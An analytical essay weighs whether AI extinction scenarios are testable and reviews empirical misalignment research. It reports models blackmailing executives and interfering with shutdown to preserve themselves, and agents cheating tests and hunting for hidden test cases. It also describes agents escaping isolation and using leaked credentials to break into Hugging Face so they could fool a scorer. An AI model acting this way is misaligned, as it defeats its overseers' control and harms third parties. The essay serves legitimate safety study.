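Like Sienicki and Sienicki, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) organise the subject without reference to the AI's design. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, they sort events in which all or almost all humans die according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. One category covers deaths that nobody intended, and the other four cover intentional killing by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals and by AI itself. They wrote an example for each category because people who hear warnings of such events so often ask, "But how?"

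The examples involve very different programs. In the example about states, governments write their red lines directly into the software of drone fleets. One automatic counterattack triggers another until a global war kills almost everyone. Hand-written rules play a large part in this disaster, and no program needs goals of its own. In the example about AI, a system that produces social media content has picked up a desire to survive from imitating people, so this scenario depends on the system's training. In the unintended case, robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve.

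This classification helps a government decide whom to regulate, because preventing a company from making bioweapons is a different job from checking a network's goals. An engineer would learn more from a list sorted by kind of program. Critch and Tsimerman's five categories cover every possible case, so no future event could prove the list wrong, and the list gives no information about whether such an event is likely.

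### What detail costs

A specific story can never be more probable than the general claim it illustrates. Let A be the claim that AI will permanently take control from humans, and let B be the further claim that the AI will be an LLM agent that reasons in neuralese. Then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Since P(B|A) is at most 1, the probability that A and B are both true cannot exceed P(A). Each added detail lowers the probability of the whole story unless that detail is certain given the rest. If a writer adds ten details, each with an 80 percent chance of being right given A and all the earlier details, then the chance that all ten are right if A is true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

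Adding details to a story can make it feel more believable, even though they cannot make it more probable. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked about a break alone. Sienicki and Sienicki see a similar danger in stories about future AI, which can describe a program's design and motives in more detail than the evidence supports.

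The arithmetic also means that critics can achieve little by refuting just one of many unlikely scenarios. If 40 mutually exclusive scenarios each have a probability of 0.5 percent, the chance that one of them happens is 20 percent. Ruling out one, with no other new information, lowers that chance only to about 19.6 percent (19.5 ÷ 99.5). A critic would lower it much more by refuting an assumption that all 40 share, such as that a misaligned system could overcome human resistance. Bostrom made the related point that if one of his routes to superintelligence is blocked, others may still be open.

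Detail makes a scenario easier to check. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they wanted people to be able to judge years later who had been right. A less careful scenario that Kokotajlo published in August 2021 got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted American restrictions on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step in text. Lifland and Kokotajlo could calculate their 65 percent figure only because *AI 2027* contained numbers to compare with reality.

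Even if everything *AI 2027* predicts up to October 2027 came true, that would not show which of its two endings was more likely. Humans lose control in one ending and keep it in the other, and both follow from the same events up to that point.

### Are LLMs the wrong program?

Critics can also object that a scenario names the wrong kind of program. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025), LeCun said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. He wants systems that learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data, remember consistently, and plan their actions. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is an early example. After training on more than a million hours of video and then less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, without any training data from those laboratories.

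Newport shares LeCun's doubts about LLMs. In his 2025 essay, he counted himself among the critics who think AI progress is stalling well short of superintelligence. If he and LeCun are right, the scenario in *AI 2027* is undermined, because its whole chain of events begins with LLM agents. Cotra's argument would also be weaker if their objection extended to her broader training method. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be less affected, since LeCun's systems are also neural networks whose weights come from training. Bostrom's argument would be unaffected because it never depended on LLMs.

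LeCun's alternative is not obviously less dangerous, because it would plan actions to achieve an objective, which is one of the abilities that arguments about power-seeking require. He says such systems would be controllable and safe by design, whereas developers have to make LLMs safe by fine-tuning, meaning extra training after the main training. People would need to examine his particular design to assess that claim.

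Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Foom & Doom 2*, also doubts that LLMs will lead to superintelligence, but he is much more worried than LeCun. He expects researchers to discover learning methods like those of the human brain. In his view, LLMs get most of their abilities by imitating human text, so they pick up human habits along with the skills. A brain-like system would instead learn mainly by finding out for itself which actions bring reward, so he expects it to be ruthless. He also thinks it could go from unimpressive to superintelligent with little further research and surprisingly little computing power.

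Steven, the reader who replied to Newport's essay, argues that such a system is possible because a computer could run whatever process the brain uses. He thinks greater speed and scale could then be enough for superintelligence, even without recursive self-improvement. He adds that LeCun and two other prominent doubters of LLMs, François Chollet and Richard Sutton, consider superintelligence at least plausible within 20 years. Another reader objected that mind reading should also be possible in principle, since the brain is physical, yet nobody seems close to achieving it. That objection is a good reason not to be confident about dates, but it does not show that a brain-like program is impossible.

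*AI 2027* depends on the further possibility that LLM agents, even if they never become superintelligent themselves, could do the research that leads to a different program. Newport called this step a sleight of hand because, in 2025, nobody knew how to make AI systems that could build advanced new computer systems on their own. His objection rested partly on the abilities of models at the time, which have since changed.

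### The record of 2026

In 2025, Newport wrote that the best coding models seemed to struggle to produce anything beyond simple demonstration programs. This is no longer true. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that coding agents had become far more useful and popular. They track the length of coding tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo estimated that this length was doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year.

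In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what task length would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any length would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a broader estimate in late 2026. It judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts the speedup five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. The range is wide and the 80 percent is a guess, but the estimate is direct evidence about the step that Newport dismissed.

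Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. Todd found his own numbers too low, even though he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

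These results undermine Newport's claim that progress was stalling. They undermine LeCun's claim less, because he spoke of *just* scaling up LLMs. As Todd notes, recent progress has also come from reinforcement learning, from giving models more time to think, and from software that turns them into agents. But this also makes LeCun's claim less reassuring, since developers can add whatever works.

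The record does not show that superintelligence is close. Superintelligence would take far more than coding skill, and coding is unusually well suited to training because a computer can often check the answer. *AI 2027* describes a harder skill, judging which research to pursue, where results take longer to arrive and data are scarcer. An agent that writes excellent code has not shown that it could win over a government or run a secret biology laboratory. At the start of its story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but it needs these other abilities to take over. It also needs a reason to turn against people, and a measure of coding skill does not show whether a program has one.

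The measured speedup is also small compared with what the scenario requires. In *AI 2027*, AI triples the pace of progress in algorithms by January 2027 and makes it 50 times as fast by September. The estimate of 1.7 covers all AI progress, not only algorithms, so the figures are not directly comparable, but most of the predicted rise is still to come. That rise could stop early if computing power for experiments runs short or new ideas become harder to find.

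Byrnes also has to consider this record, because he too expected LLMs to fall short, and they still may. But if LLM agents discover the brain-like learning method he fears, he could be right about which program is dangerous and *AI 2027* could be right about how it comes to exist.

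## Do scenarios with an unnamed program predict anything that can be checked?

Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* because it gives dates and numbers for a particular kind of program. A scenario that describes only what some future program could do gives a grader much less to check, and critics often call such scenarios unfalsifiable. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who considered a theory scientific if some possible observation could show it to be wrong.

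One of Popper's examples was Einstein's theory of gravity. It predicted a different shift in the apparent positions of stars near the Sun than Newton's theory did, so Arthur Eddington's measurement of the shift during a 1919 eclipse had to contradict at least one of them. Popper contrasted this with Freud's psychoanalysis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dives in to save the child. A psychoanalyst could attribute the first act to a repressed desire and the second to the same desire, successfully redirected. Since the theory could explain either act, neither could count as evidence against it.

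### A program that never has to arrive

Claims that something exists are also hard to refute because it might always be somewhere nobody has looked. Failing to find a unicorn, for example, doesn't disprove unicorns. A participant in a forum discussion begun by Pelle (2019), *Karl Popper*, quotes an extreme case that Popper invented, the claim that some Latin verse, spoken in the right way at the right time and place, will make the Devil appear. One success would prove this claim, but no number of failures could refute it, since someone can always try another verse. Popper believed it was false, but not because of any observation.

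The claim that some program will one day wipe out humanity has the same form. It gives no date and no design, so a million harmless programs would not refute it, because the next one might still cause the extinction. The opposite claim, that no program will ever do this, is falsifiable in Popper's sense because one catastrophe would refute it, though nobody could ever fully confirm it.

An unfalsifiable claim can still be true, and it can become testable later. Popper thought this had happened with Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. A claim that something exists becomes testable when someone combines it with a theory about what to look for. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr's theory helped them find it by predicting several of its properties. Naming the kind of program is one way to tell people what to look for. Another is to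 predict how programs will behave as they approach the dangerous level of ability, which doesn't require specifying their design.

A deadline also makes a claim easier to refute, but it may not make the test useful. Suppose someone predicts that a program will behave perfectly until 2035 and then kill everyone. The prediction is wrong if people are still alive in 2036, but if it is right, no one can confirm it in time to prevent the deaths.

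An astronomer's warning that an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years can be tested before the impact, because the same orbit determines where the asteroid will be next month, and other astronomers can look for it there. Other extinction claims may be testable only by the catastrophe itself, which is too late to be useful, or untestable even in principle. Much of the argument about AI extinction warnings is over whether they imply any predictions that can be checked early.

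### Andreessen's questions

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thought that people who warn of AI extinction had no testable hypothesis. In his defence of AI, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how people would recognise that they were entering a danger zone. He complained that the usual answer was that he couldn't prove extinction wouldn't happen.

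Andreessen was right to reject that answer, since nobody can prove that no verse will summon the Devil either. His question about the danger zone is the most useful of the three, because even a claim that can't be falsified may come with warning signs. But the same questions apply to his own assurance that AI is not the kind of software that will "decide to murder the human race". If only the murder itself could refute that assurance, people would again find out too late to prevent it.

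### What Mechanize asked for

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November 2025 by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes the most detailed version of the charge, against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three run the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the answer, since, as they write in their opening line, critics tell them that their work will destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what present training methods do to neural networks, and companies use those methods every day. Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

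This demand is fair because Yudkowsky and Soares named a kind of program. Byrnes expects the danger to come from a brain-like system that nobody has built, so his scenario implies much less about today's LLMs. Good behaviour by an LLM is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares but almost none against Byrnes. Evidence against a scenario that names no kind of program is even harder to find.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing models. In an online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they list six kinds of behaviour:

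- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical situation that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
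- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They write that these cases look just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts. The theory is that training gives a network strange preferences that only mostly coincide with being helpful. They contrast this theory with the view that making AI nice is easy.

Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is also found in humans, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They conclude that a "human drives" theory fits the list better. They add that the behaviours are rare, because millions of people use these models every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and hardly ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

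Anthropic's later explanation of the blackmail partly supports them. The company thinks its model learned the behaviour mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). That sounds more like imitation than an alien drive, but a model that imitates people's idea of a hostile machine is still worrying.

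### Human or alien?

A commenter who signs as S.K. answered the essay almost line by line on the forum LessWrong. S.K.'s best candidate for an alien drive is a fascination with spirals, an urge few people have. The model GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with them and told users to post its messages on Reddit, and S.K. sees the same interest in two Claude models. S.K. also points out that nobody had tricked Grok into its Nazi persona. By this account, xAI had only told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and almost no ordinary person would respond by playing Hitler.

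S.K. also replies that human drives would not make AI safe, because millions of Germans with ordinary human drives supported the Nazis. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared, one reader similarly called the argument about alien preferences a red herring. The reader thought a single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, probably for selfish reasons.

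Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept AI systems that are morally similar to them. S.K. answers that one superintelligent human could not kill everyone else and rebuild civilisation alone. Such a person would have to persuade others to help, whereas AI systems could cooperate much more closely. This difference is in abilities rather than drives, so a list of bad behaviours cannot settle the disagreement.

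Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the demand for evidence, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems and that a sound logical argument is a reason to worry before then. If a person can think of a way to deceive the people training a system, a future system might think of it too. The reader added that when researchers produce such behaviour in experiments, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. These are good reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they give much less support to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is a claim about what will happen.

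### Ice cream and gradient descent

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their prediction on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, but it would have been hard to predict from this that humans would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a network's wants to be just as hard to predict from the way its developers trained it.

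Barnett and colleagues object that evolution has far cruder control than gradient descent, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for". Evolution can act on a brain only through the genes, which hold very little information compared with the brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly, so they think it is more like a person's own learning, which is often predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

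Their objection weakens the analogy, but precise control helps only if developers choose the right target. S.K. gives the example of GPT-4o. Its training rewarded answers that users liked, which produced flattery, even though OpenAI didn't want flattery and its published rules for its models forbid it. S.K. also doubts the example of the child, since plenty of people have learned as children to condemn sex outside marriage but had it anyway.

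The two sides also disagree about how much developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp divide between the two. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off but cannot take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people will see failures and correct them, as developers did with successive GPT models.

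The Hugging Face breach was a failure of this intermediate kind, since the agents got past some controls but remained far too weak to take over. It does little to settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems will fail first but deny that the lessons will carry over to stronger ones. A better test would be whether the fixes developers make after such incidents still work in much more capable models.

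### How much can one observation show?

Whether an observation supports a view depends on how probable it would be if a rival view were true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that present training methods produce dangerous goals. A model then does something alarming in a test. Say that this had a probability of 0.5 if the methods do produce dangerous goals and 0.4 if they don't, because harmless models also do odd things in odd tests. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is:

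(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.05 ÷ 0.41, or about 12 percent

The alarming behaviour barely changes the probability because the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is only 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. If harmless models behaved this way only 5 percent of the time, the ratio would be 10, and the same observation would raise the probability from 10 percent to about 53 percent. A frightening result is therefore strong evidence only if harmless models would rarely produce it.

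Yudkowsky and Soares's list of six behaviours bears on at least three theories, which are that AI has alien drives, that it has human drives, and that making it nice is easy. Suppose someone gives these three equal probability, and that the six behaviours had a probability of 0.5 under each of the first two and 0.1 under the third. Alien drives and human drives would then rise from 33 to about 45 percent each, while the third theory would drop to 9 percent. On these numbers, the list is good evidence against the theory that niceness is easy, but no evidence for alien drives over human ones. The list is also weaker evidence than six results from tests chosen in advance, because Yudkowsky and Soares picked the cases from everything that models had done.

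The same arithmetic applies to good behaviour. In the first example, if the model had done nothing alarming, the probability of dangerous goals would have fallen from 10 to about 8.5 percent. If seeing a behaviour would make a theory more probable, not seeing it must make the theory less probable. So if Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail as support for their view, they must also count friendliness as some evidence against it.

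They can treat friendliness as weak evidence, and they roughly do, arguing that a chatbot's assurances mean little because its developers trained it until it gave them. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could use this reasoning to suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies might be poisoned, but this is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

But people trust the coworker partly because they have met many others and almost none were poisoners. They have no such record for superintelligent programs, and the coworker wasn't trained to seem kind, as a program might be. Suppose a safe model gives a friendly answer with probability 0.99 and a dangerous one does so with probability 0.95. One friendly answer would then lower a 10 percent probability of danger to 9.6 percent. A million would lower it almost to zero if they were independent, but they all come from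 the same weights. A model that only seems friendly because of its training would seem friendly in nearly all of them. Similarly, a bank learns little about its model from thousands of extra borrowers if they all live through the same recession.

When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They worked out where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper thought this was a legitimate way to rescue Newton's theory because the proposal led to a new prediction that could have failed. He accused Marxists of explaining away their failed predictions without making any new ones.

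Barnett and colleagues similarly accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee LLMs or how easily developers would get them to act friendly, and then declaring their theory compatible with both. The idea that a friendly model may be playing a role is a legitimate defense of the theory if it comes with a prediction about when the friendliness should fail, such as when a model gains new powers or believes nobody is checking. If no failed prediction before superintelligence would count against the idea, it protects the theory from evidence without adding anything to it.

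### Does the charge apply to both sides?

Some defenders of the extinction warnings reply that some predictions of safety are equally unfalsifiable. Suppose one person says a kitchen fire will go out by itself, a second says it will spread and destroy the house, and a third says it will spread but leave the house standing. If the fire spreads, the first person was wrong, but the fire's progress so far doesn't show which of the other two is right. On this view, someone who expects AI to become extremely capable and remain safe has no more right to complain about untestable claims than someone who expects it to become extremely capable and kill everyone.

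Others answer that Popper's test isn't symmetric. Finding a unicorn would refute the claim that none exist, but failing to find one would not refute the claim that one does. Both arguments are correct because they address different questions. Popper asked whether any observation could contradict a single claim, while the defenders are asking whether an observation could help decide between two claims. The second question is more useful for a dispute between two camps, and there the symmetry is exact, because if no possible result of an observation could raise the probability of one claim relative to its rival, none could lower it either.

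Despite this symmetry, people on either side can still be overconfident. If no evidence yet separates two views, people are left with the probabilities they started with. Someone who is 99 percent sure of doom or of safety must have got that confidence from something other than such evidence.

Some defenders say that an end point can be easier to predict than the route to it. A beginner playing the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. These are fair examples, but people trust the forecasts because they have records of many games and decays. A physicist can also predict that about half of a large sample will decay within a minute, which anyone can check without waiting the hour.

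Optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI seem to agree on most facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several LLMs to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 82 percent of which reached incompatible conclusions. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts.

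The disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, is typical. Koçak and colleagues found that they agree on what present AI can do but disagree on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun forecasts that each person will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. People can check this forecast as such assistants spread. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. A permanently controlled superintelligence would refute him, but nobody could ever confirm that the control was permanent.

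### A risk that science might not see

Researchers could try to settle the question with mathematics instead. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a formal model would need to help judge an argument that AI would cause extinction. They considered the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction, without taking a position on whether it is true. They called it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economic principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

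The argument they examined has four steps. First, people cannot specify their values perfectly. Second, a program with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources. Third, if it does this on a large enough scale, humans die, because they depend on those surroundings. Fourth, restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful program, because there are too many ways around them.

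Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a rocket. Alice says her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can be crude and still help them judge Bob's argument, but it must at least have a Moon that moves. In the same way, each step of the argument about AI requires certain features in a model. They arrived at five conditions:

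- The designers of the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate. The rules of chess are an accurate model of the game but not of a medieval war.
- The things people care about cannot be basic building blocks of the model. If the program simply chooses between an action called "help" and one called "harm", the problem of specifying human values has disappeared.
- The program must be able to change or dismantle almost anything around it.
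- Some outcomes in the model must represent human extinction.
- The model must contain at least one feature that could let the program get around restrictions, such as other agents it can influence, a way to copy itself, restrictions it can physically tamper with, or effects its designers don't know about.

They illustrate the last condition by imagining that people draw a chalk circle around a robot and order it to stay inside. The robot might persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot that never received the order, or rub out the chalk.

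The real world meets all five conditions, but nobody can calculate the best strategy for it and prove that it is best. Small models allow such proofs by leaving things out. For example, a toy world with an off switch and three other end states, like those that illustrate Turner and colleagues' theorem about power, is easy to solve, but nothing in it represents extinction, and the agent has nothing to dismantle.

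Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so one that meets all five may be too complicated for anyone to solve. A direct experimental test would need an extremely powerful program and would be reckless unless people already knew that the hypothesis was false. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the danger could be real and present scientific methods could still fail to detect it. If the danger is not real, those methods might not show that either.

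They have not proved that a manageable model is impossible. Their hypothesis is about goals pursued without limit, so it implies nothing about a real program until someone estimates how much pursuit is too much. They are more hopeful about dividing the question into smaller parts that researchers can study separately, and they cite one team that has measured how strongly Goodhart's law affects a particular machine-learning system.

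### Predictions that could fail

Both the extinction scenarios and the critics' assurances depend on premises with consequences that people could observe before any catastrophe. Some of the predictions below are the writers' own, and others follow from their arguments. One failed prediction would not refute a whole scenario, but it would make one of the premises less probable.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
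|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: present training methods will keep producing strange preferences that developers did not intend | Researchers trace nearly all unwanted behaviour to particular texts or rewards, and it disappears when they change those |
| Barnett and colleagues: knowing a network's training data and target lets people predict its behaviour | Models that behaved well throughout training often behave badly in new situations, even after more varied training |
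| Barnett and colleagues: developers will find and correct problems while AI is still too weak to take over | Faults that developers thought they had fixed keep returning in more capable models, in forms that are harder to detect |
| Omohundro: unless developers train against it, agents that plan further ahead will more often resist shutdown or seek extra resources when this helps with a task | The rate stays level or falls as agents get better at planning |
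| Cotra: very capable models will behave better when they expect people to check | Models that can tell a test from real use behave equally well in both |
| *AI 2027*: AI will make progress in algorithms 50 times as fast by September 2027 | The speedup is still below 10 at that date |
| LeCun: AI assistants will protect people from manipulation by other AI systems | Manipulation still works on people whose assistants are as capable as the attacking system |
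| Goodhart's law: the harder a system pursues an imperfect measure, the further the results will depart from what people wanted | The gap stays the same or shrinks as systems pursue the measure harder |

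## What can tests on today's models show about a program not yet built?

Researchers can test Goodhart's law before anyone builds a superintelligence. They have already seen very different programs earn a high score while defeating the purpose of the score.

### One fault in three kinds of program

GenProg is a tool that repairs software by evolution. It makes random changes to a faulty program's code, keeps the versions that pass the most tests, and changes those again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. GenProg has no neural network, and its output was ordinary code.

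In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described using reinforcement learning to train a neural network on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The network learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet the network scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average.

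Language models now do the same on much harder tasks. METR found cheating in at least 16 percent of agents' successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Some agents searched for hidden test cases instead of solving the problem.

Cases from different designs support a design-neutral claim much better than many cases from one design. One rival explanation is that the fault is a quirk of only some designs, say one in five. The chance of finding it in three unrelated designs would then be 0.2³, or 0.008. If every design is prone to the fault, the chance is close to 1, so the likelihood ratio is about 125. Three hundred cases from language models would give a ratio of only about 5, because once the first case shows that language models have the fault, the other 299 are expected under either explanation.

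The real evidence is weaker than this, because people choose which cases to publish. Lehman and colleagues collected striking stories from fellow researchers, and nobody made a similar collection of runs in which evolution worked as intended. The three cases therefore show that the fault can arise in very different programs, but not how often it does. The designs also share a feature, since each came from an automatic search for whatever scored well, whereas people wrote MYCIN's rules by hand. The cases therefore support a claim only about programs that developers build by optimising a score. That is still a broad group, which includes LLM agents and the brain-like systems that Byrnes fears.

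### Blackmail, shutdown and insecure code

Most experiments on misalignment use language models, because those are the most capable programs available. The best known, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), placed 16 leading models from several companies in simulated office jobs. In one scenario, the model handles a firm's email and learns from it that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent.

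The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and they reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use. The software developer Willison (2026) reprinted a remark by a member of Anthropic's alignment team that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. That aim doesn't make the results false. A blackmail rate of 96 percent in a scenario built to provoke it refutes the claim that these models would never blackmail anyone, but it is not an estimate of how often they do.

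Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made a wider criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human intentions in their animals. Summerfield and colleagues asked for clearer hypotheses and proper control conditions in research on scheming.

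In Anthropic's study, researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Cotra predicted this pattern. The result does not prove that the model's view of the situation caused the difference, since the researchers did not control what the model wrote, and something else may have influenced both the statement and the blackmail. Even so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if it recognises the test.

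A follow-up a year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), described four more failures in leading models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. These are new case studies, so they don't test whether the blackmail rates hold up, but they do suggest that no single motive explains all the failures. A wish to survive might explain blackmail under threat of shutdown, but it's hard to see how it would lead a model to coach a whistleblower.

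The shutdown tests of 2025 come closest to Omohundro's chess robot. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, described them in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. A model works through simple mathematics problems and is told partway through that its computer will shut down before it can finish. In early trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it. In later trials with more models and wordings, the rate reached 97 percent for some combinations.

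In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that the model resisted shutdown to preserve itself. The instructions told it both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without saying which came first. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance they had reproduced disappeared. Schlatter and colleagues also found that how often models interfered with shutdown depended heavily on the wording, though some models interfered even when explicitly told not to.

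This criticism is sound, but it weakens Omohundro's argument less than it seems to. A model that interferes with a shutdown to finish its arithmetic is doing what his chess robot does. His argument also allows designers to counteract the tendency, and in these experiments one extra sentence was often enough to do so. The experiments do not show whether a sentence would work for a more capable agent with a more important task.

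The third line of work found that narrow training can alter behaviour far outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without saying so. On a chosen set of questions about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The faulty code was the same, so the cause must have been what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

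This result has held up well. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They used three families of openly available models, some of them hundreds of times smaller than the largest language models, and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50 percent when they published their work in *Nature* in January 2026. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, traced the change to a pattern of activity inside the network that they called a "toxic persona", and found that training on only a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it.

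### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also in a test, but it wasn't designed to provoke misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string of characters as proof. By the benchmark authors' estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in.

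Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra also wrote the 2022 scenario about Alex. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

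Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings without breaking into anything, but they did not simply submit them. In their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had got its string the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore began looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some thought that Hugging Face might hold clues about how it worked, and one found working login credentials that someone had left exposed online. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

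The agents were apparently trying to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. They were trying to defeat a check on how they had obtained their strings, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have earned full marks with what they already had.

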